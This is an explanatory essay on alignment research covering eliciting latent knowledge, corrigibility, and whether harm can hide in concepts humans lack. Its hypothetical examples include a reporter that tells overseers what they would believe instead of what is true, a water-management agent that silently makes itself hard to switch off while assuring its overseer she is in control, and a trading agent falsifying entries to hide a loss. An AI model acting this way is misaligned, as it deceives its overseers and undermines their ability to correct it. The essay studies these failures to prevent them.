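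Other proposals keep the same labels and penalise some feature of the human simulator, such as its complexity. A complexity penalty should favour the direct translator when the predictor is small, because the simulator has to contain an entire model of a person, whereas the translator only has to contain the location of each human concept in the predictor. As the predictor grows, the translator may become more complex while the model of the person stays the same size, so the penalty may eventually favour the simulator. Suppose the simulator takes a billion parameters, and the translator takes 100 million for a small predictor but five billion for a large one. The penalty would then select the simulator for the large predictor.

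The builder could also penalise reporters during training for depending on the later parts of the predictor's computation, because the predictor works out the video last and a human simulator needs the video. The breaker responds with a case in which a robber first rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the predictor has represented the rigging, it can predict what people will believe before it works out whether the robber takes the diamond. A reporter trained with this penalty would use that earlier prediction and report that the diamond is safe.

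The most promising proposals compare the reporter's answers across many situations. If two break-ins are almost identical, and the reporter describes tampering only in the one where a person could see it, developers have reason to be suspicious. A dishonest reporter might learn to give consistent answers, but Christiano and colleagues thought this might take more computation than answering truthfully. They left the question open. In December 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance that ELK has a solution that works in every case, and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year.

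### What later work has established

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves part of the breaker's case. It describes the agent's environment with a causal diagram in which some variables are latent, meaning that the developers cannot observe them. In one example, an AI reads weather reports that give the temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers can reward it for correct answers about the wind, but they have no record of whether the sun was shining, so their feedback cannot depend directly on that.

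Friedl and colleagues consider agents that do as well as possible by the developers' measure under any change in circumstances. An honest agent can meet this standard, and so can one that reports whatever the evaluation would count as correct. A training method that depends only on behaviour, and does not favour some agents that meet the standard over others, cannot guarantee an honest agent because it may produce the second kind, even if the developers never give wrong feedback.

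The theorem doesn't show how often training would go wrong. It also doesn't apply to methods that look inside the agent or favour one capable agent over another, as the penalties in the ELK report are meant to do. Friedl and colleagues also show that correct feedback can give an agent an incentive to be honest under certain conditions.

Another of their examples resembles the water overseer's position. A drone and its human supervisor receive the same data from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The supervisor can see every point in the data but cannot interpret them, so the shapes of nearby objects are latent for her, even though the drone can estimate them well from the same data.

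A more basic problem is that the intended map may not exist. Christiano and colleagues admitted that they could not say precisely what the direct translator should compute, or why anyone should expect it to be possible. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a condition that guarantees a translation for a single concept. In its setup, two reasoners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each variable must account for everything the observations have in common, so that once it is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. This is called mediation. Alice wants a guarantee that her variable can be computed from Bob's, whichever variable he uses.

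Wentworth and Lorell proved that she can be sure of this if and only if her variable also has a property they call redundancy, meaning that X₁ and X₂ each determine it alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. Anyone can estimate it from either of two well-separated parts of the gas, and once they know it, the details of one part reveal nothing about the details of the other. The "only if" half holds because Bob's variable might be X₁ itself, which trivially accounts for whatever X₁ shares with X₂. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁ and, by the same reasoning, of X₂. Both halves still hold approximately when the conditions hold only approximately.

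If the overseer is Alice and the agent is Bob, the theorem guarantees that c exists for any concept of Alice's that separate parts of her observations each fully reveal. The presence of a cat often qualifies, because each half of the video reveals it. A skilled hack shows up in neither half, so the theorem does not guarantee that a translation exists for the concept she most needs Bob to translate, though one may.

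The theorem also assumes that the two reasoners make the same predictions and that the overseer's concepts explain every correlation between the observations. These assumptions fit badly when the agent knows more than she does. The water overseer, for example, has never noticed the correlations that P explains. Even where c exists, the theorem gives no reason to expect training to find it rather than c*.

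Two proposals from 2026 try to solve the human simulator problem. One of them, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), describes a predictor whose language separates facts from acts of communication, so it can assign different probabilities to "someone hacked the camera" and "a person wrote that someone hacked the camera". Developers ask about the fact, because asking about the statement would only tell them what a person would say. The predictor must also name the hidden causes it relies on, and training penalises it if their probabilities do not support its conclusion. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't fully resolve ELK. The method covers only beliefs that the predictor can put into words, and a false story might be as consistent as a true one, as the breaker argued in 2021.

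*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes showing a language model feedback from evaluators of varying quality and telling it how good each evaluator is. In use, developers ask the model to behave as if an ideal evaluator were judging, hoping it will extrapolate from the difference between careless and careful evaluators. It could plausibly learn that better evaluators catch more hacks. But every evaluator it is shown thinks in human concepts, and one natural extrapolation is a person who uses those concepts perfectly, which is the reporter that defeated the proposal for better labels.

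### Modelling what the overseer believes

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Lang and Forré instead ask what developers can learn from an overseer's ratings if the developers know what she believed when she gave them. A rating based on a false belief is still good evidence about her values, as long as someone can identify the belief.

Their model of the overseer assigns features to each course of events. It also describes which features she would believe were present after each thing she might observe. If w is the list of weights she puts on the features, λ(ξ) the features that a course of events ξ really has, and ε(o) the features she believes in after observing o, then

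true value = w · λ(ξ), and her rating = w · ε(o).

Suppose the vault has two features, a safe diamond and a hacked camera. When the video looks normal, the overseer believes that the diamond is safe and the camera is working, and she gives a rating of 10, so the weight on a safe diamond must be 10. When the video shows obvious signs of a hack, she thinks the diamond has an even chance of being safe and gives a rating of 2. The even chance contributes 5, so the weight on a hacked camera must be −3. If the AI had a plan that lost the diamond and hid this perfectly, she would rate it 10. A learner that took her ratings at face value would also give it 10, while one that modeled her beliefs would give it its true value, −3.

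Ratings do not always determine what she values. If nothing she could observe would make her suspect a hack, her ratings would fit a weight of 50 on a hacked camera as well as a weight of −3. Lang and Forré call this remaining uncertainty ambiguity. It disappears when any two permissible sets of weights that imply the same ratings for everything she might observe also imply the same value for everything that might happen. Her beliefs must vary enough for her ratings to determine every weight that affects those values.

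Developers are unlikely to know the overseer's beliefs and concepts exactly, so Lang and Forré require only a second model that covers the true model of her. The second model covers the true one if, for any weights she might have, it has weights that reproduce both her ratings and the true values. It can have many more features than she does. If it covers hers and leaves no ambiguity of its own, developers can use it to infer her values. They can get a covering model by, for example, finding a linear translation, in which each of her features is a weighted sum of features in the larger model.

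Lang and Forré suggest looking for these features inside a foundation model, a large network trained on very broad data. Developers would adapt the model so that its internal representations match what the overseer believes when she gives a rating, and learn her weights from those representations. They would then apply the weights to the model's representation of what really happened. This makes good use of something like c*, since developers must predict her mistaken belief before they can correct for it. But the method also needs an accurate representation of what happened, in features that mean the same thing when developers learn the weights and when they apply them.

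The method cannot reveal what she would think of P. She has no belief about P after any observation, so her ratings are consistent with any weight on it, and the developers can rule weights out only on other grounds. Using a model that covers hers cannot remove this ambiguity and may add to it. If two sets of weights in her model agree on all her ratings but disagree about some course of events, the covering model must contain a counterpart to each, and the counterparts will disagree too. The method is better suited to the hacked camera, where she has the concept but holds a false belief.

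Even the intended map c drops whatever her concepts can't represent, and what it drops looks like noise to her. A comment on *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the ELK report, argues that the translation can still be unambiguous about everyday facts, such as where the diamond is.

### Asking an agent whether it is still correctable

Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a person who asks a language model whether it is now completely honest. The model predicts which answer the person is most likely to believe, so it answers yes.

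An overseer who relies on the basin of attraction similarly has to ask whether she can still correct the agent. Suppose the water agent has copied its schedule into the controllers at each pump to reduce network traffic. If she switches the agent off, the pumps will keep following the schedule for a month. She tests the off button every week, sees the agent stop, and concludes that she is in control. If she asks the agent whether she can still correct it, it will tell her about the pumps if it answers through c, but it will say yes if it answers through c*, because that is what she would conclude from the tests.

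She approves of the second answer whether or not it is true, so her approval no longer depends on whether she can correct the agent. In this part of the basin, her feedback therefore doesn't push the agent toward corrigibility. She would have recognised the fault at once if someone had told her about it, so in the toy model it should count as readable error, which she fixes at rate k. Translation through c* makes it unreadable. The same thing happens when she asks about a successor that the agent has helped to design.

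Christiano thinks that ELK and corrigibility probably share their core difficulties. In a comment that Gillen quotes in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, he guesses that researchers are usually better off working on ELK, where the goal is much clearer. It seems to him that an agent that honestly tells people what is going on has the core of corrigibility, and that lying about a tampered sensor is the central way to fail at it. The ELK report does not try to clarify what corrigibility is. Gillen separates ELK from the basin argument because ELK researchers try to understand in theory why an agent would be honest, whereas the basin argument relies on people finding and fixing faults as they go.

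Solving eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) would not guarantee corrigibility, since a reporter could answer every question truthfully while the system it reports on resists being switched off. But overseers seem to need at least a partial solution to ELK to correct an agent, because they can't fix problems that its answers conceal.

Christiano's argument for self-correction suggests that a corrigible agent would choose c without anyone training it to, since it could easily predict that its overseer would rather know the diamond is gone than go on believing it is safe. An agent that has both maps and wants to do what she prefers would therefore use c. If it had only c*, it would have a reason to work out c, or at least to warn her that its answers only predicted her own opinion.

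This assumes that the agent already wants the overseer to be informed. If that aim comes from her feedback, training rewarded the agent for informing her only where she could tell whether it had. The same feedback is also consistent with an agent that only wants her to believe she is informed. Such an agent may understand her preferences very well. If she asks whether an AI should answer questions through c*, it says no, because that is what she thinks. It also says no when she asks whether it does so itself, because she believes it doesn't.

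So to be inside the basin, an agent needs more than a rough knowledge of what she wants. It also has to apply her preferences to the world as the agent itself represents it, rather than to the picture she would form. If it does this with a faulty version of c that mistakes one hack in five for a real cat, it has a reason to look for its errors, and it will find some when later evidence shows that the room was empty. An agent that answers through c* and predicts her perfectly has no such errors to find, because it counts an answer as right whenever it matches what she would conclude.

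## Whether harm can hide in events humans have no concepts for

An agent that answers through the intended map, c, honestly tells its overseer what is happening in her own terms, but it has to leave out whatever has no counterpart in those terms. So even if the agent is perfectly honest, she still has to worry about what its answers omit.

### The tiny machines

In 2021, Christiano described a hard case in which an agent plans to build tiny machines that people have no way to describe. The early part of the plan looks fine in human terms, because people seem to be in charge and keep making decisions. But in the agent's terms, the machines could easily overpower everyone, and computers made of them are steering the future.

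Suppose the overseer asks whether people are in control. The agent translates what it knows into her concepts, finds people giving orders and nobody stopping them, and answers yes. She could instead ask whether people are safe and free to think things through as they would like, but that answer may also be wrong, since the machines may be influencing people's conclusions. This can happen without anyone hacking a camera, and adding cameras would not help.

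If harm can hide in events humans have no concepts for, an agent could answer every question honestly and still leave the basin of attraction without its overseer noticing. Christiano originally expected this problem to be severe, but after more thought he tentatively concluded that things will probably be all right unless something unrelated to mismatched concepts goes wrong first. He then set alien concepts aside and worked on misleading observations, a change he thought made his research problem more concrete and tractable.

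### Why only describable consequences might matter

Christiano claims that events people cannot understand are a problem only if they have consequences people can understand. If the machines never change anything that anyone could describe, it is hard to say whom they have harmed. If they kill people, take their property or manipulate their decisions, people can describe those results even without understanding the machines.

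He adds that people don't have to decide today whether they are really in control. They need to stay safe and keep thinking well, while the agent keeps their options open and acts on their wishes later. If their thinking goes well, they will eventually learn about the machines and everything else in the agent's ontology. They can then judge whether their control was real, and people today can defer to that judgment without knowing what it will be.

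Waiting is risky if others act in the meantime. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) describes a condition under which people could wait without losing much influence. The assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI might do to shape the distant future, a group of people of about the same size could do something comparable and end up with about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can use for whatever they later decide they want. For example, if a rogue system with a tenth of the world's computers buys chip factories because they will be valuable later, agents working for the owners of the other nine tenths can buy chip factories too. People would keep about nine tenths of the influence and could take their time deciding what to do with it.

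People's own agents cannot copy the rogue system exactly, because it has a fixed goal and they do not. The assumption is that a good plan for reaching a fixed long-term goal can be turned into a good plan for gaining influence. This assumption matters because banning the tiny machines may not be an option. If the machines are a powerful tool, people's agents may have to build them too, and hold them for owners who don't yet know what the machines are.

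Wei Dai doubted that an agent that respects people's short-term preferences could compete with one that doesn't. People may fail to understand a subtle strategy and so be unable to copy it, and the agent might respect that mistake too. Christiano replied that the preference he had in mind was less like "start a car company" and more like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". The agent would choose the strategy, so the overseer would not have to understand it. But she would then depend on the agent's judgment that the influence is still hers, and Christiano says in the same exchange that a user may be unable to tell whether she is in control.

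A comment headed *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* lists another difficulty, that AI systems are easier to build for goals that are easy to check. Counting paperclips is much easier than checking whether people will still control the tiny machines in twenty years.

The next part of Christiano's argument concerns interference with people's thinking. People can say in their own terms what they want for their thinking, such as that nobody should drug them or tamper with their brains. To spoil their thinking, the machines must have effects that can be described in those terms. In his example, the machines slightly bias brain events that people had assumed were random, favoring whatever eventually leads people to make more paperclips. If the agent understands that the events are biased, people can find this out without knowing how the machines do it. They would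 then stop trusting conclusions that they had trusted partly because they believed the events were random.

But the agent might know about the machines without knowing what they will lead to. Perhaps it looks only a few weeks ahead, while people would take decades to realise they were unhappy with the result. Christiano answers that an agent that is causing this problem, or could prevent it, must somehow be reasoning about the long-term effects. The reasoning may be abstract, for example that whoever has these machines will control most of industry. People have words for this reasoning, and they need the agent to share it but not to explain how the machines work.

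The reasoning might also take place inside computers made of the machines. Christiano says the agent would then either have grounds for expecting those computers to produce a certain effect or be simulating them, and in both cases there would be knowledge to translate. He grants that extracting this knowledge may be hard, but not because of the missing concepts.

This part of the reply covers only harm that somebody intends or foresees. The water agent lets P rise to save electricity, and may never have considered what P does to the mains over ten years. It can damage them without reasoning about the long term, so there would be nothing to translate. Honest translation does not seem to be at fault here, because the agent is simply ignorant, as builders who used asbestos were, and better translation could not have helped. But the fault remains in the agent, and neither the agent nor its overseer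 has a reason to correct it.

### Ten thousand brain events

The biased brain events can be put into numbers. The figures here are an illustration and do not come from Christiano. Suppose that 10,000 events in someone's brain can each go one of two ways, and that scientists believe both ways are equally likely. The number that go one way should be close to 5,000, with a standard deviation of

√(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50.

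Suppose the machines push 5,200 of the events in the direction that favours paperclips. This is four standard deviations above 5,000, and chance would produce a count that high about once in 30,000 tries. An overseer who saw that count would have very good reason to suspect interference.

To see it, though, she needs someone to sort the events by whether they push toward or away from paperclips, which a brain scan doesn't show. One neuron may push toward paperclips by firing and its neighbour by staying silent, and both may reverse when the person thinks about something else. If she only counts firings, she may well get about 5,000.

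A roughly correct rule is not much better. If she sorts 60 per cent of the events correctly, she should expect to count 5,040 in the paperclip direction, which is less than one standard deviation from an even split. She would need about 250,000 events for the bias to stand out as clearly as it did with perfect sorting.

She could search for the right rule, but about 30 in a million arbitrary rules would give a count of 5,200 or more by luck. She could rule those out by testing them on fresh events, but that helps only if the right rule was among the million. The right rule depends on how small changes in a brain add up to a decision about paperclips years later, which the agent knows and she doesn't.

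So she has to ask the agent whether the events make any outcome she would care about more likely. The agent says yes if it answers through c, but if it answers through c*, it says the events are random, because that is what she would conclude from the scans. Christiano's reply therefore requires the agent to translate effects honestly, even where it doesn't need to translate mechanisms.

A proof by Friedl and colleagues suggests how hard this is to train. In their model, if an evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent with the best possible training score will repeat those mistakes instead of being honest. An overseer who rewards the answer "random" whenever events look random to her makes this kind of mistake. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only when the overseer is confident that it is wrong. This would remove many such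 mistakes, but not this one, because she would be confident that the honest answer is wrong.

The theorem also assumes that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables. Friedl and colleagues set mismatched ontologies aside, and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's own model. Honesty is therefore hard to guarantee even without alien concepts.

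Translating effects is still a smaller task than translating everything. *A hermeneutic net for agency* (2023), a blog essay by TsviBT, describes explaining a game between chess grandmasters to a beginner. The beginner knows what it means to attack a queen, but "weakening the pawn chain" doesn't translate well into such terms, and spelling it out move by move amounts to teaching the concept. Telling the beginner who is likely to win doesn't require mentioning pawn chains. Christiano is betting that all the questions people need answered to stay safe can likewise be answered without teaching them new concepts.

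### Narrow elicitation

An appendix to the ELK report develops this bet. It describes a task called narrow elicitation, in which the agent has to answer only questions that already make sense to the overseer, and only where the answer would be clear to anyone who understood what was happening. The agent does not have to teach her new concepts, and important events may happen that she has no way to ask about. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance this is enough to use powerful AI safely. If AI systems can keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their later selves.

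The most important questions are about why things look normal. Suppose a camera shows people living ordinary lives. The overseer assumes that the AI met their needs, that they carried on as usual, and that the camera recorded it. The picture would be the same if the camera were pointed at a film, if the people were actors, or if tiny computers controlled some of their neurons. In each case, the scene looks normal only because someone deliberately made it look that way. The agent has to tell the overseer whether her explanation is correct. If it is not, the agent may say that things look normal by chance or for reasons she cannot understand, because either answer is enough to warn her.

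Suppose Alice asks Bob for the capital of France and he says Paris. The overseer believes that he remembers it from school. If a tiny machine has replaced the part of his brain that stored this memory and is producing the answer, the agent must not confirm that belief. If Alice then asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10 and he says 7, the overseer expects no explanation beyond chance, so the agent may answer "chance" even if machines in Bob's brain made him say 7.

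Christiano had hoped people could learn from the agent that seemingly random brain events were biased toward paperclips. With this second case, he and his colleagues give up part of that hope. The ELK report accepts that narrow answers cannot distinguish noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand. The overseer can learn that the people on camera are alive, but not that somebody has subtly steered what they will come to want.

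Christiano and colleagues therefore try to make steering ineffective without having to detect it. In their example, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips picks a ten-second advertisement, and five years after watching it a viewer decides to devote her time to making paperclips. Nothing in those five years would have looked wrong to her. But she could have seen many other advertisements instead, and had no strong preference among them beforehand. After nearly all of the others, she would think a world full of paperclips is bad. So the agent should use her average judgment across the futures that looked equally good to her in advance.

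Suppose there were 1,000 possible advertisements, and score each verdict out of 100 (the scores are invented).

| | Paperclip world | Ordinary world |
|---|---|---|
| Her verdict after the chosen advertisement | 100 | 5 |
| Her verdict after each of the other 999 | 2 | 60 |
| Average over all 1,000 | 2.1 | 59.9 |

An agent that consulted only the viewer as she turned out would make paperclips, but one that used the average would not, even if nobody ever discovered what the advertisement had done.

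The method relies on manipulation being rare unless somebody selects for it, and it goes wrong when good thinking is rare too. Christiano and colleagues imagine that people go mad unless the air has nearly its present composition, but too slowly for an observer to notice. Averaged over many possible atmospheres, most of the verdicts would come from people who had gone mad, and the agent would take their conclusions as correct. The proposed remedy is a presumption in favour of the conditions to which people are adapted. Favouring whatever would happen by default would not work, because the default may include an adversary's actions.

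The agent also has to report honestly on futures that will never happen, including ones in which an adversary chose differently. Christiano and colleagues say this may be a further step beyond ELK. They call the averaging idea their current best guess and consider it plausible enough that researchers should not reject a solution to ELK merely because it can't recognise subtle manipulation. The overseer still has no worked-out defence against the most worrying thing the tiny machines could do.

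### Questions with no settled answer

Narrow elicitation needs questions with clear answers, but in a sufficiently strange world the overseer's questions may not have them. If machines have replaced half of someone's neurons, the overseer's concepts may not determine whether that person is still alive, so even an honest agent could have no correct answer to give.

Christiano and colleagues answer that such cases are a warning sign. In a world that is going well, nobody has trouble telling whether people are alive and healthy, so if that becomes unclear, something has already gone wrong. The overseer could refuse any plan that would make it unclear.

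One suggestion is to ask where a strange object came from. Suppose an agent is told to make a strawberry from scratch. It may be debatable whether the result counts as a strawberry. But an ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from the seed of an earlier plant, and so on back to plants that existed before the agent did anything unusual. The agent's object has no such history, and the agent can say so even if it cannot explain how it made the object.

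A mistaken human concept can also be good enough. Suppose the overseers believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, and ten guests fall ill after a party. If the cause was flu, the agent should say that miasma was present, because the word refers to whatever actually produces that pattern of illness. If someone got the guest list and poisoned all ten, the agent should say there was no miasma, even though the overseers would see the same pattern.

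Refusing every unclear case, however, could mean refusing some great benefits. A treatment that gradually replaced dying neurons with artificial ones might be one, yet it would raise the kind of question that counts as a warning under the rule. People who refused all such things could fall behind those who did not, and Christiano assumes in his reply that people remain competitive. The rule is safest for decisions that can wait.

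### Harm that becomes describable too late

The ELK report gives a more detailed version of deferring to later selves. Each person judges only the near future, such as whether she will be fed and unhurt tomorrow, and picks the version of tomorrow's self (or somebody else) she would most like to hand the decision to. That delegate picks the next in the same way. After many steps the delegates understand much more than the first person did, and the last of them judges the agent's long-term plans, so nobody has to form an opinion about the tiny machines before they are able to.

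Small errors could make this process go wrong. If each daily handover has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake that nobody later reverses, the chance of at least one in thirty years is about two in three. Christiano and colleagues accept the risk as reasonable and essentially unavoidable, since people already depend on a similar chain in which today's choices shape who will be choosing tomorrow. The comparison is fair for accidental errors but weaker if an agent or an adversary is searching for changes that each delegate will fail to notice, which nobody could do very well before.

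People may also learn the truth too late to act on it. If they discover after thirty years that the machines run everything, the machines may ignore them if they object. Christiano and colleagues expect a competent agent to foresee this, because it can predict that future people will be unhappy to have lost their power without predicting anything else about what they will want. The agent can use the same reasoning about power that an unaligned AI would use to seize it. This solves the problem if the agent is inclined to act on the prediction, or at least to report it honestly when asked.

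Some harms may not fall on people. Christiano and colleagues mention that people might need new concepts to judge whether an alien form of life matters morally. Suppose that the tiny machines can suffer. For thirty years, nothing bad happens that anyone could describe. Then people acquire the concepts they need and conclude that they allowed a great wrong. One can still claim that only describable consequences matter, if that includes consequences people will only be able to describe later. But this doesn't help people prevent the harm in the meantime, because they cannot yet ask the question that would reveal it.

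### Ideas that are new to everyone

Q Home (2025) argues in *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* that people by default care only about things they could easily understand or influence, which is a stronger claim than Christiano's. Anything too hard to grasp could not have become part of human values in the past, and new values grow out of old ones. So people care about diamonds and how they look, but hardly at all about quantum entanglements between a diamond's atoms and other atoms. Q Home compares everything beyond human understanding to noise. People don't care what goes on inside it, but they want to predict it because it might build up into a catastrophe.

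Q Home draws from this the practical rule that an agent should, by default, avoid having effects that run through things people find hard to understand. The agent may paint a car pink, but it may not arrange droplets in the air to make the car look pink. It may let a pink car affect someone's state of mind because she notices it, but not subliminally. Under this rule, the tiny machines would not be allowed to touch anyone's neurons, even if nobody could say what harm they were doing.

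In the comments, David Manheim objected that people sought out delicious food for thousands of years without understanding its chemistry or their own brains. They could judge a dish by tasting it, but could infer little from that about dishes unlike any they had tried. He expects simple extrapolations of human values to fail increasingly as the world becomes less familiar. Q Home replied that an agent can avoid changing the link between food and taste without knowing any chemistry. This is a good answer for an agent that only has to avoid disturbing things, but it helps less if the agent has to bring about something new.

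TsviBT argued in the same comments that some values are about things nobody fully comprehends. For example, a friend can always surprise you, and that is part of the point of friendship. Q Home answered that in such cases people care about comprehensible properties of an incomprehensible thing, just as someone might want a random-number generator to keep its current algorithm without knowing what the algorithm is.

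TsviBT's more serious objection was about steering. An AI that could kill everyone would have to do much novel thinking, so human values must still guide thinking that uses ideas no human has had. According to *A hermeneutic net for agency*, some mind must eventually work with ideas "novel and alien to humanity" and use their power for ends that people like. One character in the essay's dialogue proposes asking an honest AI what its plans will do and rejecting the harmful ones. The other replies that unless somebody has aimed the AI at effects people want, all its plans will have large effects they dislike. People would then reject every plan, and the AI would be aligned only in the sense that it does nothing.

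Q Home proposed a chain of AI systems, each a little more complex than the last. A simpler system might care about a diamond as a basic object, while the next one models the world as clouds of atoms. If the simpler system could automatically find which cloud was the diamond, it could tell which of the more complex system's plans would preserve it. TsviBT suspected a shell game, in which the hard step keeps moving out of sight. Q Home conceded that specifying a language in which an AI can be both safe and useful more or less restates the problem, but thought that the principle about human understanding shows how to construct such a language.

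TsviBT's objection does not refute Christiano's claim about harm, since an alien idea that led to disaster would have consequences people could describe. But it does show that honest reports of those consequences only let an overseer veto plans. Someone still has to think of plans worth approving, and people can match an unaligned AI only if some of those plans use ideas that no person understands. In Christiano's scheme, the agent has to devise these plans. It must apply the overseer's wish to remain in control to a world full of things like the tiny machines, although it learned about that wish only from her reactions to things she could describe.

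## Whether the agent and the overseer mean the same thing by corrigibility

An agent can correct itself even if the overseer can't read its concepts, but it has to understand some of hers. Christiano's argument relies on the agent predicting that she would object to being misled or losing control. To predict this, the agent must identify which events in its own model of the world she would describe that way. If it identifies the wrong events, it can try hard to keep her informed and still fail.

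### Whether it is easy to tell that someone is being misled

In a 2017 essay, Christiano claims that, given a description of a plan, telling whether it misleads someone is "objectively a relatively easy prediction problem", by which he means easy compared with devising a deceptive plan. Suppose a trading agent wants to hide a loss from its owner. To choose which entries to falsify, it has to predict what the owner will look at and conclude, and compare that with what it knows to be true. Those are most of the steps needed to tell that the owner is being misled. Christiano also expects the problem to get easier with intelligence, because a smarter agent predicts its overseer better. If developers soon build agents that predict people well enough to be corrigible, he expects far more capable successors to have the same ability.

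Christiano reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on corrigibility, considers this judgment of what is easy very anthropocentric. People can tell that a friend is being misled partly because their brains are much like hers and they can imagine being in her place. A mind built differently might have to work it out step by step. But Christiano's comparison doesn't depend on this shortcut, because a mind that finds it hard to follow people's beliefs should also find it hard to deceive them on purpose.

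This is a good answer for deliberate deception, but the water agent didn't set out to deceive anyone. Its overseer's belief that all is well is a by-product of saving electricity, so there is no deceptive plan whose difficulty we could use for the comparison. The agent also needs a standard for what counts as being misled. Someone who thinks her table is solid all the way through is mistaken by the standards of atomic physics, but she wouldn't want an agent to correct her over dinner. The agent has to work out which differences between her picture of the world and its own are mistakes that matter to her.

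That requires a translation. If the agent translates through the indirect map, c*, as in the hacked camera example, it can sincerely want the overseer not to be misled and still never find a case in which she is.

Yudkowsky and Christiano are closer on corrigibility than this dispute suggests. Yudkowsky's intuition is that corrigibility has a "simple core", which might be the same for aliens trying to build their own corrigible AI. Christiano says this corresponds to his own intuition that corrigible behaviour is easy to learn. Yudkowsky would not rely on the core unless people could formalise it and check it themselves, because an AI that seemed corrigible while it was less capable than humans might behave in extreme ways when it later reconsidered the same principle. Christiano expects the principle to shape how the agent reasons, without the agent considering it explicitly. In 2017 he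 gave roughly even odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance and that plays an important part in analysing AI systems.

### If human concepts have no counterpart in the agent

Wentworth thinks that most human concepts are summaries that keep only the small amount of information about one part of the world that matters elsewhere. To tell whether a lorry will fit under a bridge, for example, you need to know its height and almost nothing else about it. His natural abstraction hypothesis adds that a wide range of minds will arrive at approximately the same concepts.

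In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guesses that most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky comes from this hypothesis, which he thinks Yudkowsky rejects. He then works out what he would believe if he rejected it too. If a faithful translation of human concepts into the agent's ontology were too long to fit in the agent, the agent could not represent what people's words mean, so it could not reliably do what they meant. If it wanted to keep humans around, it would use its own version of "human", and might replace people with something that fitted that version and needed fewer resources. Corrigibility would fail as well, unless the concept was so natural that it could be translated even into a very alien ontology. Wentworth thinks a 99 per cent probability of doom would be reasonable in such a world, but he gives Yudkowsky perhaps a 10 to 20 per cent chance of being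 right about the hypothesis.

Wentworth says that this version is oversimplified. What he would actually expect is a translation that exists but is long in the agent's internal language, so that developers would need great precision to instil it. A standard result in learning theory gives some idea of the cost. Suppose a learner considers every rule that can be written in L bits, and picks any rule that fits its labelled examples. To be 99 per cent sure that the rule is wrong in at most 1 per cent of similar cases, it needs no more than about

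100 × (0.69L + 4.6)

examples. For a concept that takes 100 bits this is about 7,400 examples, and for one that takes a billion bits it is about 69 billion. (Real networks don't learn this way, but they too tend to need more data to learn a more complicated rule.) The result also covers only cases like those in the examples. Even a short concept of "misled" comes with no guarantee in situations where the overseer could never have supplied a label.

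Yudkowsky's reply was less sweeping than the view Wentworth had attributed to him. He expects some overlap between human and AI concepts that only serve to predict the natural world, and would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects less overlap for concepts about possible actions, and least for what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on facts about the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand", a concept people have because thinking takes effort. An AI might have nothing that corresponds to effort, and might instead sort problems by which of seven methods solves them. He allows that "easy to understand" could be general enough to have a counterpart in an AI, but he counts both corrigibility and human values as heavily reflective.

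Corrigibility might depend partly on facts about people. An agent that runs a system of pumps could give its overseer a complete log of 400,000 valve movements or a page of prose. The page would leave out nearly everything, but it would probably inform her better, because what counts as informing her depends on how people read and what they forget. Similarly, whether the agent has persuaded her or manipulated her depends partly on which ways of changing her mind she would accept as fair, and the agent couldn't learn that by studying the pumps.

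Another participant, who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, remembered Yudkowsky as the more optimistic of the two about ontology identification, because the idea of carbon atoms in a diamond is stable. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's reply to Wentworth. Unlike diamond, which can be defined using only carbon atoms and bonds, "in control" can't be defined without mentioning people.

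Wentworth answered about a year and a half later. He agreed that an AI would not use "easy to understand" as people do, but thought the concept might still be a natural one for predicting people. Developers could then use it, as long as they didn't expect the AI to care about it by default. He had also come to doubt that corrigibility is reflective. Yudkowsky describes it reflectively, by imagining how an error-prone AI would want an AI it built to behave, but the same behaviour may also have a non-reflective description. Wentworth's candidate is the way a sensible agent treats a subgoal. A cook who goes out for eggs to bake a cake won't wreck the kitchen to get them, and will turn back if she decides to make soup instead. If corrigibility is like this, any mind that divides its plans into parts may already have something close to it. The idea seems more promising for staying out of the way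 and accepting changes of plan than for keeping a person informed, since the cook can get the eggs without anyone understanding what she is doing.

Yudkowsky raised a separate concern in his reply, and guessed that it accounted for more of the disagreement. He doubts that machine learning can reliably point an AI in any direction its builders intend, even if a short enough translation of that direction exists during training. Wentworth didn't think they disagreed much about this, because he doesn't expect such training to work either and puts his hopes in other ways of giving an AI a goal. Better translation wouldn't solve this problem, because an agent might have exactly the overseer's concept of being misled and still not care whether she is.

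### Modelling a concept and acting on it

Several commenters on Wentworth's post didn't see the difficulty. They argued that an AI capable of running a company would surely know what people mean by "company" and could translate its own concepts into human ones. One of them, ozziegooen, compared such an AI to a physicist who knows relativity and quantum theory but can still answer a school question about mechanics in the terms the examiner expects.

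Another commenter made a similar argument from the opposite assumption, that an AI couldn't understand human concepts at all. Such an AI couldn't read human books either, so it would have to rediscover science through its own experiments, which might take decades. An AI that can learn what people know about electrons can probably also learn what they value.

Human concepts may also be useful to an AI that doesn't share them. One commenter argued that an AI that has to predict people will do better if it represents what they are trying to say about their values, including what they would say after more thought. Similarly, knowing the right answer to a sum helps in predicting the mistakes students will make. But the commenter saw little reason to expect these representations to shape the AI's own goals in a way people would like.

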